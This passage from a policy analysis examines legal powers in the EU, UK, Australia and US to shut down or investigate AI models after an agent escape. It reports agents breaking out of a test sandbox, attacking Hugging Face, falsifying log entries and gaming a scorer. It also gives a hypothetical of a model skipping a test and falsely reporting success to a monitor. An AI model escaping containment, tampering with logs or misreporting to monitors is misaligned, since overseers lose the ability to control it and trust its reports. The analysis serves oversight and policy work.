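The Commission has a better argument about models that are already on sale, because Article 55 imposes continuing duties on their developers. The July evaluation also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June. If that release reached the EU, OpenAI would find it hard to claim the exemption for that model. Its position looks strong for the research model. That would be a weakness in a law meant to deal with systemic risk, since developers usually run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them. No court has ruled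 on the point.

### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but the earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Another set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

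Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has not named the companies that received the security questions. Euronews reported in October that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the AI Office had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient. Constantin could not independently verify that report.

The companies may not have had to answer. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer, while a request by formal decision has more legal force. For general-purpose models, Lawfare understands that companies can also be fined for not responding. As of October, Hardwareluxx noted, outsiders had not established whether the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic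 were simple requests or formal decisions, and the Commission had neither found an infringement nor imposed a penalty.

The Commission has been more forceful in public. In September a spokesman said it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control, and pointed out that the Commission could have models restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It is also building its own secure test environments to check developers' claims. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents and how well people can monitor models. The European Commission's notice of the meeting does not mention a qualified alert. By December, Mätzler reports, the AI Office had opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

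The European Commission's AI Office may lack the staff to use its powers fully. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Full access to a frontier model's weights and infrastructure is useful only to evaluators who know what to look for, and AI developers compete to hire the same specialists.

### The stop button

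The AI Act also has a rule closer to a literal kill switch. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because an abrupt stop can be dangerous, for example if the system is controlling part of an electricity grid.

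The person who presses the stop button works for the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank that screens loan applications or an employer that sorts job candidates. The organisation must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not give the government a stop button or require a way to stop the underlying model, which may be serving thousands of other customers.

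A system counts as high-risk if it is used for purposes such as recruitment, credit, policing or critical infrastructure. An internal cybersecurity evaluation like the one in July is not one of the listed uses. The rule is also not yet in force. The EU's 2026 amendments delayed it until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as machinery, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

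### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory powers. It is part of a government department and relies on agreements with developers. After an escape, it could ask OpenAI for the model, the logs and an explanation, but OpenAI could lawfully refuse.

Ministers have some powers under other laws. The Export Control Act 2002 can restrict transfers of sensitive technology abroad but, according to Mondaq, would not directly stop a British company from using British technology at home. The much broader Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security and existing law may not be enough. Such regulations could probably require a data centre to disconnect a system. But the act is for extreme cases, and the government did not use its emergency powers even during the COVID-19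 pandemic.

Some members of Parliament wanted a more specific power. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, which the Labour MP proposed for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in "an AI security or operational emergency". Ministers could not have used these powers until they had made the regulations. According to Mondaq's summary, the conditions were reasonable grounds to believe that the technology had been compromised and was likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life. These conditions might not have covered OpenAI's agents in July, because "compromised" usually means that an intruder has taken over a system, and no intruder had taken over the agents.

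Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. He called them a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical national infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government had rejected the proposal by 14 September.

There is a reasonable case for that decision. The bill would already let ministers direct the organisations it regulates, including large data centres, to act against cyber threats to national security, so a separate AI power might add little. British officials cannot shut down machines in another country, and most frontier models come from American companies. The headline of Hale's report quotes a blunt version of this objection, that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". Shutting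 down a whole data centre would also cut off its other customers, who might include hospitals and banks.

Clement-Jones's argument is strongest for systems that run in Britain. If somebody ran an open-weight model on rented British servers and lost control of it, the data centre's operator could stop it but a foreign developer could not. If Britain relied on general cybersecurity powers, officials would have to work out during the emergency whether those powers applied to a model that nobody had hacked.

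Some critics think the proposal deals with only part of the problem. In June the American export order cut British users off from Anthropic's two models without warning, and a British kill switch would not prevent that. ITPro reports that this has led to calls for British firms to rely less on foreign technology. Mondaq adds that hosting a model in Britain would not be enough, because the American company could still connect to the data centre and shut the service down.

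### Australia

Australia's strongest existing power protects the systems that an escaped agent attacks. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the home affairs minister can authorise binding directions to the operator of an important asset, such as a power network or a large data centre, during a serious cyber incident. If the operator is unwilling or unable to act, the government can, as a last resort, take direct control in the sense used earlier by having the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, intervene in the operator's computers. But the power covers assets in Australia, so even if it helped remove an agent from an Australian network, the model behind the agent could keep running in America.

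Australia's Parliament can investigate what happened, but its committees cannot order a company to change or stop a model. In August, a month before the Medicare breach became public, the government backed the opposition's plan for a joint select committee on AI, according to MLex's *New parliamentary committee on AI to be established in Australia* (2026). The committee's subjects include national security and the adequacy of existing laws. Australian parliamentary committees can normally summon witnesses and demand documents, and either house can punish a refusal as contempt, with up to six months in prison for a person or a fine of up to A$25,000 for a company. That fine would be negligible for OpenAI, and a summons has little force against an executive who stays in California.

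OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its strategy chief, to the parliamentary hearing on 6 October, where he gave up the company's defence of its late notice. In November, a minister tabled emails and text messages that show how the two sides communicated. These are a poor substitute for OpenAI's internal logs, which would show what the agent did and when staff could have noticed.

Separately from the committee's work, the government has announced an Office of AI in the prime minister's department and signalled plans for mandatory national standards and legislation. In *From patchwork to playbook*, Clayton Utz expects the legislation to reach Parliament early in 2027.

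## What would the proposed shutdown laws require?

Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would each let a cabinet secretary order a company to stop running an AI model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security and require developers to keep a working way to shut their models down. The FRONTIER Act would give the Department of Commerce a power that covers a company's internal work but applies only to more extreme dangers. The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, although its supporters present it as an answer to that breach.

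### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the bill, H.R. 9917. Lieu's office published a draft, dated 13 July, of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the same coverage thresholds, reporting deadline and maximum penalties in the introduced bill and quotes the same exclusion for tests, so the draft appears to match the introduced bill on at least those points.

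An AI system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, offers it to outsiders through a hosted service or a programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the total. The bill exempts anyone who operates or provides a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

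A developer that releases its model's weights for free would often fall outside these rules, because it might not host the model or earn much from it directly.

The thresholds could change. The department would have to update the definitions of covered entity and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the systems and how developers make the weights available. The department could therefore extend the law to more companies, or exempt some, without another vote in Congress.

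### What a covered company would have to be able to do

The department would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department identifies as risky
- shut the system down

The bill does not define the difference between shutting a system down and stopping inference. A developer might reasonably take "shutting down" to include ending any training and disconnecting the model from its tools.

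The department would also have to consider requiring measures milder than a shutdown when there is evidence of a credible risk. These include slowing inference, reducing the system's computing power, disabling a single capability, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The department would have to consider that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A hospital or power company that relies on the model might tolerate a switch to last year's version but would not tolerate a sudden stop.

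The company would operate all of this itself. Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

The duty has two weaknesses. The bill requires companies to "maintain" the capability but does not expressly require them to test it, although the department could add a testing requirement by rule. It also excuses any technical defect, however serious, that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. An exception for minor faults makes sense, but on the plain wording, a company that discovered during an emergency that its shutdown mechanism did not work could take 30 days to repair it without violating the law.

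### Covered incidents and emergency orders

Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident", provided they happen outside testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
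- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of the last kind include a system that changes its safety restrictions without authorization and one that gains access to its own weights.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The homeland security secretary, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, could then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The secretary would also have to determine that an incident "has occurred", so officials who expected a disaster could not issue an order until one of the four events had taken place.

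A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Preserving the weights would keep the evidence intact and allow the company to restart the model later. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

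The company could petition the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order within 60 days. Anthropic had much less recourse in June. However, the order would have no expiry date, and the bill does not require the secretary to lift it once the danger has passed. A company might have to go to court to end an order that was justified when the secretary issued it.

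The maximum civil penalty would be $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and $20 million a day for a violation of the emergency provisions. The department could impose penalties only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, which would be too late to stop a dangerous system. To stop it sooner, the secretary could refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court for an immediate injunction. Unlike existing federal law, the bill would give developers a clear legal duty that the judge could enforce.

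### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The draft is dated three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight days before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible, so the drafters were probably not thinking of an escape that began in a company's own test. Even so, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the breach and the June export order against Anthropic.

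OpenAI earns far more than $500 million a year, but the bill's revenue rule counts only revenue from "such technology". If a company qualifies when any one of its expensive systems has earned enough, OpenAI would qualify through the models it sold in 2025. Its duties would then extend to its other expensive systems, including the unreleased research model. The phrase "a covered technology of such covered entity" gives this reading some support, because it suggests that one company could have several covered technologies.

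But the rule could also mean that a system is covered only if it is on sale and itself earned $500 million in the previous year. The research model could never qualify on that reading, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol would not have qualified in July either, because OpenAI had only begun releasing GPT-5.6 in late June, so it had no revenue from 2025. Broadband Breakfast also reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. The broader reading makes more sense as policy, because the narrow one would leave every new model outside the law until at least the January after its release. Homeland Security could probably settle the question when it updates the definitions.

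The testing exclusion is the more serious obstacle. An event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. Homeland Security could argue that the July evaluation stopped meeting this definition when the agents reached the public internet. By then, OpenAI no longer controlled the agents' environment, and Hugging Face's servers were real.

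OpenAI would have a good reply, because the bill also excludes "other structured testing" and leaves the term undefined. If red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, other structured testing presumably includes tests outside one. OpenAI was still running its evaluation when the agents broke into Hugging Face. The exclusion appears again in the definition of a loss-of-control scenario, so a court could not easily dismiss it as a drafting error. OpenAI would probably win this argument on the present text. The department could not change the result by rule, because its power to update definitions does not extend to covered incidents.

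Some exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately provoke models into hiding things or resisting shutdown, and having to report every time they succeed would discourage careful testing. Congress could protect such testing and still cover a case like July's by limiting the exclusion to behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment.

If the exclusion did not apply, officials would still have to show that one of the four events occurred. There is no public evidence of deaths, $100 million in damage or resistance to the shutdown. Loss of control fits best, though OpenAI could argue that the agents pursued the intended goal, a good result on the test, by means it did not intend. That defence seems weaker, because breaking out of a sandbox looks much like changing a safety restriction without authorization.

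An emergency order would have added little in July, because OpenAI was already stopping the runs. Its report to the department would have been due by 4 August, 15 days after it linked its agents to the break-in and two weeks after its public statement. The bill's investigative powers might have been more useful, because CISA could have subpoenaed documents and testimony about the warning signs from late May.

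The bill might, however, have required OpenAI to report the Medicare incident. If the agent was in training when it entered the Australian portal, the exclusion for testing might not apply. OpenAI had the incident on record by 12 August, so it would then have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But that report would have gone to Homeland Security, and the bill does not require anyone to warn the organisation whose systems an agent has entered.

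The bill also probably would not have let Homeland Security issue an order in the June case, because there was no covered incident. The jailbroken Fable 5 did what the researchers asked, without sabotage, concealment or a goal of its own. Commerce could still have sent the same export letter, because the bill does not limit that power.

### Incidents with no minimum harm

The bill can also apply to events that hardly anyone would call an emergency. Suppose a company uses a covered model to write software. The model skips a test it was told to run, then reports to the program monitoring its work that the test succeeded. An engineer notices an hour later and runs the test. On a plain reading of the bill, the model has concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism. The developer would have to report this within 15 days of learning of it, and the homeland security secretary would have the legal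 basis for an emergency order.

It is unclear how often this would happen, because the bill defines neither concealment nor a monitoring mechanism. If a false statement to any automated checker counts as concealment, a model with millions of users could produce a great many covered incidents. If concealment requires something like intent, officials would have to prove something about the model's internal workings that even its developer may be unable to establish.

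Orders would have to be proportionate, so a court would be unlikely to uphold a full shutdown over one skipped test. This offers some protection, but the limit would not apply to reports. A cautious company would have a reason to report everything, and the few reports that matter could be overlooked among many trivial ones.

Still, Congress should not wait for harm. If a model hides what it is doing, its monitors may be unreliable, and officials would want to know this before anyone is hurt. It would make sense to set a low threshold for reports and a higher one for shutdown orders, but H.R. 9917 uses the same definition for both.

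### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), separates reports from orders. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July. The two sponsors had released an earlier 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

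The basic duties apply to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers that spend more have additional duties, such as annual audits. The incident rules and the emergency power apply even if a developer has not sold anything, so they would cover OpenAI's research model if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

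A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Losing control of a model counts, even if it causes no harm. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by someone who is not a lawyer, concludes that any model that breaks out of its test sandbox would be reportable. That seems right, although the bill does not define loss of control. Deception counts only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The bill's exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, so OpenAI could not have used it to avoid reporting the July escape.

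The public might not learn much from these reports. Developers would report incidents confidentially, and the department's annual report to Congress, due from 2028, would contain only anonymized and aggregated information, though one of the sponsors, Erin Houchin, called the July escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

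To issue an emergency order, the commerce secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a danger that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The July break-in was a cyberattack of this kind, but nothing made public so far shows a risk on that scale. OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape, but Commerce probably couldn't have ordered a shutdown over it.

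The word "imminent" may restrict the secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of harm. A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so a secretary could use this wording against a model that had done nothing yet. A developer would answer that Congress plainly meant an emergency.

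An order could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, in whole or in part, so Commerce could stop one evaluation and leave the company's public products running. By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow it. It would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order and show the developer the information behind it. The provisional order could last no more than 45 days.

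To continue the restrictions, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts. The secretary would have to lift an order once its stated conditions were met or the danger had passed. These limits are much better than the open-ended order in H.R. 9917.

The FRONTIER Act, however, gives developers less access to the courts at the start than H.R. 9917, under which a company could go to the D.C. Circuit immediately. Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the secretary had issued a final one. A company could lose the use of its main model for 45 days without an ordinary appeal to a judge, and if the order then lapsed, that appeal might never become available.

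Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. Yet the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism. The FRONTIER Act seems to rest on the assumption that a company will be able to carry out an order, whereas H.R. 9917 would require the company to prepare to do so.

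The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to that procedure, and H.R. 9917 does not. Homeland Security might therefore lose its power over the most dangerous incidents while keeping it for smaller ones. The same rule could stop Commerce from using an export letter as an improvised shutdown order, though Commerce could argue that the June letter had a different ground, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

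### California's earlier bill and its new proposals

California had tried to require a shutdown capability two years earlier. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered very large models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down fully and promptly, including the training itself. The requirement would have applied only to copies the developer controlled. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law based on cost and size could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. H.R. 9917 uses the same $100 million figure for computing costs, so it is open to the same objection, although Homeland Security could change the threshold.

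The shutdown power that Newsom's expert panel recommended in November 2026 has a narrower trigger than either federal bill, because it applies only when a system is dangerous and the company refuses to contain it. The state would have had no reason to use this power in July, since OpenAI did not refuse.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block some of the panel's other proposals. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. That would probably rule out California's proposed mandatory audits and 48-hour reporting deadline. The list does not include shutdown orders, and the rule that makes the federal procedure exclusive applies only to federal officials. California might therefore keep a shutdown power but lose the reports and audits it would use to decide when a shutdown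 was needed. A developer could still argue in court that the federal scheme left no room for a state order.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Remedy | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A covered incident has occurred outside testing | Homeland security secretary, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | Proportionate action, up to full shutdown, with no expiry date | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
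| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Suspension or restriction of development, deployment or internal use, for 45 days and then renewable 90-day periods | Hearing on the provisional order; federal district court in Washington after a final order |
| California panel (November 2026) | A company refuses to contain a dangerous system | State officials | Shutdown order | Would depend on the state law |

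### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals had become law by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast reports that H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January. His party will control the House from then, and has just elected him to its fourth-highest position there.

The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. According to Saxena, Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November, and that the parts of the original package could be combined for a floor vote in December. The bill's treatment of state law has since become disputed. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place, but the text had not been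 published a week later. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from going further, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Lieu and Moran could then rewrite the testing exclusion to account for the July breach. California's recommendations are at an earlier stage, since the legislature would still have to turn them into a bill.

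## What access does a government need to test a system that has escaped?

Before officials order a company to stop a system, as either House bill would allow, they need evidence that it is dangerous. After an escape, the best evidence usually comes from the record of what the system did, the reasoning it wrote down, and the staff who were running it. To learn what the system might do next, officials also have to run it, preferably on secured machines at the developer's premises and with its safeguards off. They will seldom need their own copy of the weights, which are the riskiest thing a developer could hand over.

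### What each level of access can answer

At a minimum, a developer can give testers the same access as any customer. They send requests and read the answers, which is called black-box testing because they see only the inputs and outputs. After an escape, this can show whether members of the public could get the released version to misbehave in the same way. It exposes almost no secrets and no customer data. But a refusal is hard to interpret, because it may come from a filter in front of a model that could do the damage.

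Developers can switch safeguards off for a tester. They can remove the filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. They can also supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside testers both kinds of access in 2025, though no tester had continuous access for more than three weeks.

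Britain's AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, with the company's cyber filters off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Ordinary queries would probably not have revealed this difference. Such access is dangerous because anyone who steals the tester's login also gets an unfiltered model.

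Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this "chain of thought" can help explain why an agent did something. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the METR and Redwood report on the July breach, found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. The report also corrected the first explanation of the breach, finding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

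A model's written reasoning is not fully reliable, since it may leave out what led to an action. Developers also guard it closely because a competitor could train a model on it. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts, but OpenAI let them publish only 30.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. A tester can use it to check how easily a developer's repair after an escape can be undone. A repair that a little extra training undoes would offer no protection against someone who stole the model. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that ordinary requests do not. A developer can allow fine-tuning without handing over the weights, but the tester may end up with a more dangerous model than the one that escaped, and must then delete it.

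White-box testers can inspect a model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. They might look for signs that the model is concealing something its written reasoning does not mention. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warned in May that without deeper access, governments may soon find it hard to verify developers' claims about loss of control. That seems plausible, but methods for reading a model's internals are still immature, so officials should not expect to establish what a model was trying to do by inspecting its weights.

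A tester can examine the system's internals on the developer's premises without taking a copy. The advantage of a government copy is that officials could keep testing if the company stopped cooperating. But it would also give spies and criminals a second place to steal the model from, and anyone who stole it could run it.

Investigators need the company's logs, its internal messages and interviews with employees to learn when OpenAI's staff first noticed a problem, because none of these levels of access would show that. Logs can show which systems an agent entered and what it copied, and training records can show whether it had behaved the same way before. This access is the most intrusive because logs may contain customers' data. Search law and trade-secret law limit what officials may take.

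Employees take a risk when they talk to outsiders. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whichever account is right, a government inquiry would learn more if the law protected employees who spoke to it.

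### What happened and what could happen next

A forensic inquiry reconstructs an escape, mainly from logs, transcripts and witnesses. A capability test runs the model to estimate what it could do in other circumstances. Steps that make an escaped model safe can prevent capability testing. After OpenAI deactivated its research model, METR and Redwood could not query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. So the investigators could describe what the agents had done but could not test whether they would have done something worse.

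METR had proposed broader access in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. A deeper inquiry would involve retraining the model without parts of its training data to find out which parts had caused the behaviour. That could be very expensive for a large model, so a government would probably reserve it for the most serious cases.

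Officials should secure the records first and run the model only once they have a safe place to do it. H.R. 9917 would help because it requires a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights and telemetry. Even a well-equipped capability test can mislead, because models may behave differently when they detect a test.

### The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

The METR and Redwood inquiry shows that outsiders can learn a lot quickly, even though a company can keep a lot from them. OpenAI offered the three investigators two days on its premises at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August, for six days in total. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, and they eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. They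 also spoke with nine of the company's researchers.

With this material, Wijk and colleagues established that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. A government given the model but not the transcripts could not have discovered this.

OpenAI agreed to seven questions and ruled out everything else, including how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The question of a wider pattern has since become important. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, in the lawsuit California filed in November, said the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident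 Technical Report* says that CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, checked the company's key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's own adviser.

Agents had falsified log entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, a problem that investigators of ordinary accidents rarely face. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. But OpenAI has reported that agents compromised parts of its infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had altered records in that time. A government could reduce this risk by requiring developers to keep a second copy of the logs that agents cannot reach.

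The investigators also had too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They report that the agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and that others probably remain. OpenAI provided the computing for free, about $400,000 worth over six days. A public investigator would need a comparable budget and, ideally, a different developer's model for the analysis.

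A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong praises the investigators but calls OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wants investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, required by law if companies will not grant it voluntarily. The comparison is useful because the board can compel evidence and chooses its own questions. Its reports also cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so the companies involved have less reason to hide things. An AI version would need the same independence, but Congress might reasonably hesitate to keep its reports out of lawsuits, because there is still little other regulation to hold developers to account.

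### What became of the September promises

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for such work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A short delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but a company could also use this rule to postpone embarrassing findings.

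Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements differ considerably:

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
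| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff it may freely interview |
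| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic seems to have come much closer to keeping its promise. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

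OpenAI's assessors have useful access, but not the access Altman described. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and their raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what OpenAI refuses.

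Under Transluce's terms, the public report would have to leave out findings about an internal model like the one behind the July breach. The full report would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the terms don't provide for giving it to a government. A law could require that officials also receive the full report, including the evidence left out of the public version.

Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. That gives readers a useful warning, but an employee's account of ignored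 danger signs might still never appear in the report.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though its publisher is suing OpenAI. Its main complaint, that a company should not have the final say over what an independent investigation examines, still seems right.

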